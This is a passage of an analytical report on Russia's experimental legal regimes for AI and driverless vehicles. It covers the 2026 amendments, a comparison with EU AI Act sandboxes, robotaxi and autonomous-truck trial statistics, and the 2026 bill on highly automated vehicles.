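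Three senators drafted that bill, which reached the Duma in February 2026 and passed its first reading in April, according to Sostav.ru. The Duma adopted it on 10 June. It removes the legal barrier condition, raises the maximum term from three years to five, and gives participants the right to ask to leave. Maxim Topilin, who chairs the Duma's economic policy committee, argued that the longer term would give time to test a technology's safety and prepare legal changes, and would spare companies repeated extensions, ПРАЙМ reported.

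The upper house approved the law on 17 June, according to the Federation Council's announcement (2026), and the law takes effect on the day of official publication. The announcement predates Putin's signature and publication, so it does not show that the law is in force.

Under the old rules, an experimental regime was an exemption from existing law. The amendments expressly let a regime's programme impose duties that general law does not contain. Where no rule exists, the programme becomes the first binding rule on the subject. The government could use this to regulate AI quite strictly, one group of participants at a time, but participation is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the terms can stay out.

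### How the EU's sandboxes differ

The EU AI Act also provides for "regulatory sandboxes", but these have a different function from Russia's experimental regimes. Zemlyannikova (2025), in *Экспериментальные правовые режимы как механизм внедрения цифровых инноваций*, likewise treats Russian regimes and regulatory sandboxes as separate legal tools. The EU column below follows the Act as adopted in 2024, before the 2026 amendments.

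| | Regime under Law 258-FZ | Sandbox under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the rules | Named provisions do not apply to participants, or different ones replace them | The Act still applies, but authorities do not fine a provider that follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith |
| Supervision | The economy ministry, the sector regulator and a business association | The national AI authority, joined by the data protection authority where personal data are involved |
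| Liability | Whoever caused the harm, with compulsory insurance | The provider, under EU and national liability law, with no special insurance duty |

Russia's experimental regimes exempt companies from demanding laws instead of helping them comply, as European sandboxes do. The EU model would make little sense in Russia, where until 2026 there was no AI statute to comply with and there were hardly any fines to waive. The two systems have similar rules on compensation, though Russia's are arguably stricter because they require insurance.

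The Russian and EU rules also resemble each other on data. The EU Act lets sandbox participants develop certain systems in the public interest using personal data collected for other purposes, and requires them to delete the data afterwards. The comparison is less useful for driverless cars, because the Act leaves most vehicle safety rules to separate EU legislation.

### Objections from legal scholars

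The usual argument for legal experiments is that they lead to better laws. Davydova (2022), in *Experimental Legal Regulation as a Means of Ensuring Sustainable Development*, presents them as a way to test legislative decisions so that lawmakers make them carefully and they achieve their goals. For example, testing a rule for driverless taxis on one fleet can reveal problems before the rule applies across the country.

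Critics reply that the experiments have made the law harder to follow. Efremov (2024), in *Перспективы развития экспериментального правового регулирования*, identifies growing fragmentation in the rules on experiments. Law 258-FZ applies throughout the country, but Moscow also had its own law, and regions may set up regimes within their own powers, so two companies on the same street can be under different rules. Law 258-FZ reduces the problem by requiring a public register and a list of the provisions each programme suspends, though people still have to look these up.

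Competitors have a different complaint, which is that a participant may do things its rivals may not. Under the law, applicants have equal rights, and other companies can apply to join an existing regime and should be admitted if they meet its conditions. However, the first applicant proposes those conditions in its draft programme, so an early mover such as Yandex has a chance to shape the entry requirements for later applicants. The ministry and the regulator can remove conditions that look designed to keep rivals out, if they notice them.

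The rights of people who never agreed to take part are harder to protect. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova warn that any exception from general law may lead to violations of third parties' rights. Law 258-FZ requires the company to tell customers how its special rules differ from the ordinary ones, and a customer who then goes ahead is considered to have consented. Anyone using a public service must also be told how to get it outside the experiment.

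A pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car has no such choice, other than to avoid the test area. The company must announce its status and put up signs at the entrances to the area, and it must pay if it injures someone. The pedestrian can complain to the company or challenge the officials' decisions.

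## What the Moscow and driverless vehicle trials have shown

The driverless vehicle trials are a good test of whether legal experiments lead to better laws, because they have run on public roads since 2022 and a permanent law is now before the Duma. But robotaxis in Moscow still have a test driver at the wheel, and officials have published too little about the trucks for anyone to judge how safe they are.

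### The Moscow AI experiment

Moscow's AI experiment under Law 123-FZ is separate from the driverless trials, some of which also take place in the city but under Law 258-FZ. The AI experiment was due to end on 1 July 2025. This section does not yet cover how many organisations joined, what they built, what officials concluded or whether anything replaced it, because the search for its results is still to be done. The city may have published this information.

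Lawmakers meant to use the results to decide whether to change the law. A useful evaluation would name the companies that received anonymised data, describe what they made with it and report any case in which someone identified a person from it. Without this information, another region could not tell whether access to chest scans had improved diagnosis enough to justify the risk to patients' privacy.

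### Chernyshenko's forecast of March 2022

The government approved Yandex's driverless car regime on 17 March 2022. A press release from Digital Economy, the business association that reviews proposals for regimes, quotes Chernyshenko in Russian (*Правительство утвердило программу ЭПР по эксплуатации беспилотного транспорта*, 2022). He said this first regime had made it possible to introduce driverless transport faster and "remove regulatory barriers to launching the project". He added that driverless cars "could become an organic part of city infrastructure as early as 2025" if the trials succeeded.

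The programme allowed cars with a test driver in the passenger seat to use the streets of Moscow, Innopolis and Sirius, a federal territory on the Black Sea coast. Cars with no test driver inside could run only in Innopolis and at Skolkovo, an innovation centre in Moscow. A remote operator could connect to help if necessary. Yandex chose part of Yasenevo, a district in south-west Moscow, for its first taxi service in the city and planned to charge the same as for an ordinary taxi.

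The regime therefore removed the barriers to starting a trial, as Chernyshenko said, but it did not open Moscow's ordinary streets to cars without a test driver on board, which would have required a further rule change. Dmitry Ter-Stepanov, a deputy head of Digital Economy, said in the same press release that live testing would help change the general rules in three years, or by 2025.

### What the first car regime produced

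The regime ran from April 2022 to November 2024, and the robotaxis made more than 92,000 trips in that time, according to www1.ru (2025), which cites the business news outlet RBC. About 70,000 were in Sirius, 20,000 in Innopolis and only 2,000 in the Moscow district of Yasenevo. Moscow was the only large city in the trial, but it accounted for only about 2% of the trips.

The cars drove 8 million km in automated mode. www1.ru reports that they drove 50 km without a test engineer in the cabin. This figure is so low that it may be missing the word "thousand", but even 50,000 km would be only 0.6% of the total, so the regime tested supervised driving almost exclusively.

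Vladimir Voloshin, head of the economy ministry's digital development department, called the trial one of the most successful experimental regimes. He said the supervised mode had "proven its effectiveness" and that developers could move on to higher levels of automation. At a meeting in November 2024, Yandex, whose vehicles were being tested, joined four ministries and Digital Economy in deciding to extend the experiment. The plan was to continue until 2028 with some changes.

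*No Human Factor Doesn't Mean No Accidents* (www1.ru, 2025), citing RBC, reports that the economy ministry counted 36 accidents, 26 in automated mode and 10 while a person was driving. The ministry blamed the self-driving car for two and other road users for the rest. The article does not mention injuries or how serious the accidents were.

These figures equal roughly one accident per 310,000 km of automated driving. If both of the accidents blamed on the car happened in automated mode, the rate for those was one per 4 million km. The second rate is an incomplete guide to safety because it depends on who was blamed. If a driverless car brakes hard for a plastic bag and the van behind hits it, the van's driver will probably get the blame, even though a human driving the car in front might have kept going.

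The ministry's total also leaves out the accidents that test drivers prevented, so a car whose driver had to intervene every hour could have the same accident record as one that never needed help. Telling them apart would require data on how often the test drivers intervened.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Yandex moved slowly towards unsupervised driving. In August 2023 it began tests in Yasenevo with nobody behind the wheel. The tester sat in the passenger seat and could stop the car with a button but could not steer it, according to www1.ru's *"Yandex" started testing its robotaxis in autonomous mode* (2023).

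In January 2026 Yandex was offering robotaxi rides in central Moscow, but only to its own staff. According to www1.ru's *Yandex's Robotic Taxis Begin Rides in Central Moscow* (2026), the head of Yandex Taxi, Alexander Anikin, said 100 robotaxis could carry ordinary passengers in the city that year. By July the company planned to have 200 on the streets by the end of the year, half to carry passengers and half to collect road data. Its press office told the city news agency Агентство «Москва» (2026) that the commercial launch would also come before then. Meanwhile, several cars were carrying staff between its offices, with a test driver on board.

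By the end of November, the public could order a robotaxi in Maryino and Lyublino, in south-east Moscow. Passengers had made just over 1,000 trips at a test price of one rouble each, Агентство «Москва» reported, citing Yandex. Each car takes up to three adults and stays within the test zone. A test driver sits at the wheel, which the company describes as a requirement of the current rules and an extra safety measure.

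Driverless cars did not become a normal part of city transport by 2025, and in Moscow they still had not by late 2026. Chernyshenko had said only that they "could" if the trials succeeded. The economy ministry judged the first trial a success, so a successful trial was evidently not enough. Moscow's robotaxis still need a paid employee in every car, so Yandex is not yet saving on drivers' wages, and that saving is much of the commercial reason for building them.

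The rules seem to be partly responsible for the delay. Four years after Chernyshenko said the regime had removed the barriers to launching the project, Yandex cited regulation as a reason for keeping a person at the wheel. The requirement may well be sensible in a crowded city, but it suggests that officials were less convinced by the first trial than their public comments implied.

### Driverless trucks

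The truck trial began in 2023 on the M-11, the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. By April 2025 its 67 trucks had driven 5.8 million km and carried more than 640,000 cubic metres of cargo, according to the transport ministry, as cited in SeaNews' *Беспилотных грузовиков прибыло* (2025). An operator rode in each cab, but had moved to the passenger seat in 2024. On 9 April 2025 trucks also started running on the Central Ring Road, which circles Moscow well outside the city, according to Russian Highways' *Unmanned truck traffic launched down the Central Ring Road* (2025).

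In May 2025 www1.ru reported a distance of more than 9 million km, still with 67 trucks. If both totals are right and count the same thing, each truck averaged about 48,000 km in no more than two months. That is nearly 800 km a day without a day off, more than the length of the M-11. This may just be possible, but it is more likely that the earlier total was out of date or the two counts used different methods.

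Later totals should be more reliable because they come from a platform that records the trucks' movements through ERA-GLONASS, Russia's emergency call system for vehicles. In August 2026 the transport ministry reported a fleet of 121 trucks and more than 20 million km driven on four motorways since 2023, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Больше 20 млн км проехали беспилотные грузовики в России с 2023 года*. The latest count, from 19 November, is 129 trucks and more than 22.5 million km, according to ПРАЙМ's *Беспилотные грузовики проехали более 22,5 миллионов километров без аварий* (2026). The fleet has nearly doubled since the spring of 2025.

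In November 2025 the government extended the truck regime to 2028 and added Bashkortostan, Perm Krai and Sverdlovsk Oblast, three regions in and around the Urals. The decree allows trucks to drive with nobody in the cab from 2026, according to Business Magazine's *Pilot Project for Using Unmanned Trucks on Public Roads Extended Until 2028* (2025). The trucks must be able to stop safely if their software fails, and test drivers must have no criminal record.

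Operators do not appear to have used the permission to run trucks without a driver in the cab. In October 2026 the transport minister, Andrei Nikitin, told the Duma that the ministry planned to bring such trucks onto public roads in 2028, Российская газета reported. That is two years after the decree first allowed them and the year the extended regime is due to end.

In June 2026, a Yandex truck with a trailer drove about 700 km from Moscow to St Petersburg with no human intervention, while a test driver sat in the seat. Yandex published an uncut eight-hour video of the journey, according to CNews' *Автономный грузовик впервые в России совершил 700-километровую поездку из Москвы в Санкт-Петербург* (2026). The company claimed this was a first for Russia. Its trucks had already been using this road for about three years, so it seems that a person had usually stepped in at least once on earlier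 full-length runs.

### How much the distances prove

The transport ministry and ПРАЙМ both say the trucks have had no accidents. A brief search found no reports of crashes involving them, but this is weak support because a minor motorway collision might not make the news.

It is surprising that the trucks had no accidents at all. At the robotaxis' rate of 26 accidents in 8 million km, they would have had about 73. Motorways are much easier than city streets, with no pedestrians or junctions, so the trucks should have had far fewer. But most of the robotaxis' accidents were the fault of other people, and the trucks also share the road with other drivers. The ministry may be leaving out collisions that the truck did not cause, or very minor ones.

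Even if the record is perfect, it says little about the worst crashes, because these are rare with human drivers as well. Suppose that human truck drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million km. This is a round number chosen for the arithmetic. A fair comparison would need the real rate for trucks on the same Russian motorways. The expected number of crashes is the rate multiplied by the distance:

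- Over 9 million km, human drivers would have 0.09 fatal crashes.
- Over 22.5 million km, they would have 0.225.

If fatal crashes happen independently of one another, the chance of having none is e raised to the power of minus the expected number. For ordinary drivers covering 22.5 million km, that chance is about 80%, so the trucks' clean record does little to show that they are safer. It would take about 300 million km without a fatal crash, some 13 times the current total, to be 95% confident that the trucks' rate was below the assumed human rate.

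The record is more informative about more common types of crash. If serious crashes, including those that injure but do not kill, were ten times as common as fatal ones, human drivers would have an average of 2.25 of them over 22.5 million km and would avoid them all only about one time in ten. A clean record would then be fairly good evidence that the trucks do no worse than ordinary drivers when an operator is on board, but it would not show how they would do with an empty cab.

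The most useful missing figure is how often operators take over. In August the ministry said its public counter would also show the share of distance driven without an operator taking the wheel. Lawmakers would learn far more from that share, broken down by road, weather and company, than from another few million kilometres of driving.

### The bill on highly automated vehicles

The trials have led to a bill, though later than Ter-Stepanov expected. The transport ministry was working on it by May 2025. The government submitted it to the Duma on 13 November 2026, according to parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Агентство «Москва» reported that the bill's explanatory note describes permanent rules for driverless vehicles outside the experimental regimes, to apply from 1 September 2027. If the Duma keeps that date, the permanent rules will take effect almost five and a half years after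 the government approved the first regime.

According to РАПСИ, the bill covers three levels of automation. At level 3 the car drives itself, but a driver must take over when it signals. At level 4 it needs no driver under set conditions, and at level 5 it can handle any road situation. The bill would also require every vehicle to have compulsory motor insurance, a "black box" that records continuously, and a connection to ERA-GLONASS.

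The bill would let cars at levels 4 and 5 drive themselves only while connected to a remote support service, whose operators would watch them and could take control. The operators would have to report accidents to the traffic police, and to stop or restrict a vehicle if the interior ministry, the FSB or certain other agencies demanded it. Remote support was already part of the 2022 programme, so the bill builds on the trials. But going by the figures for the first car regime, Yandex had barely tested remote support without an engineer in the car, and lawmakers would be making permanent rules for this mode of driving with very little public evidence.

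Liability is the weakest part of the bill. Whoever was controlling the vehicle at the time of an accident would pay, with the level of automation taken into account, but the bill does not specify who that is when the car drives itself. Suppose a level 4 taxi hits a parked car while a remote operator watches without intervening. The operator could argue that the software was in control, and the developer could point to the operator's duty to watch. If neither has to pay, the owner does, because the law treats a vehicle as a source of increased danger. The victim would probably be compensated eventually, but the companies could argue for a long time over who owes the money.

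The insurer could also recover its payout from an owner whose failure to install a required software update caused the accident or made the damage worse. Premiums would not depend on drivers' age or experience and would include a surcharge set by the Bank of Russia. A foreign manufacturer would need a representative in Russia who provides a bank guarantee and shares liability for defects. The transport ministry has until September 2027 to draft separate amendments setting penalties for breaking the rules.

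On 27 November, two weeks after the autonomous transport bill reached the Duma, companies were asking deputies to speed up their work on it, according to *Бизнес просит ускорить рассмотрение в ГД законопроекта об автономном транспорте* (Ведомости, 2026).
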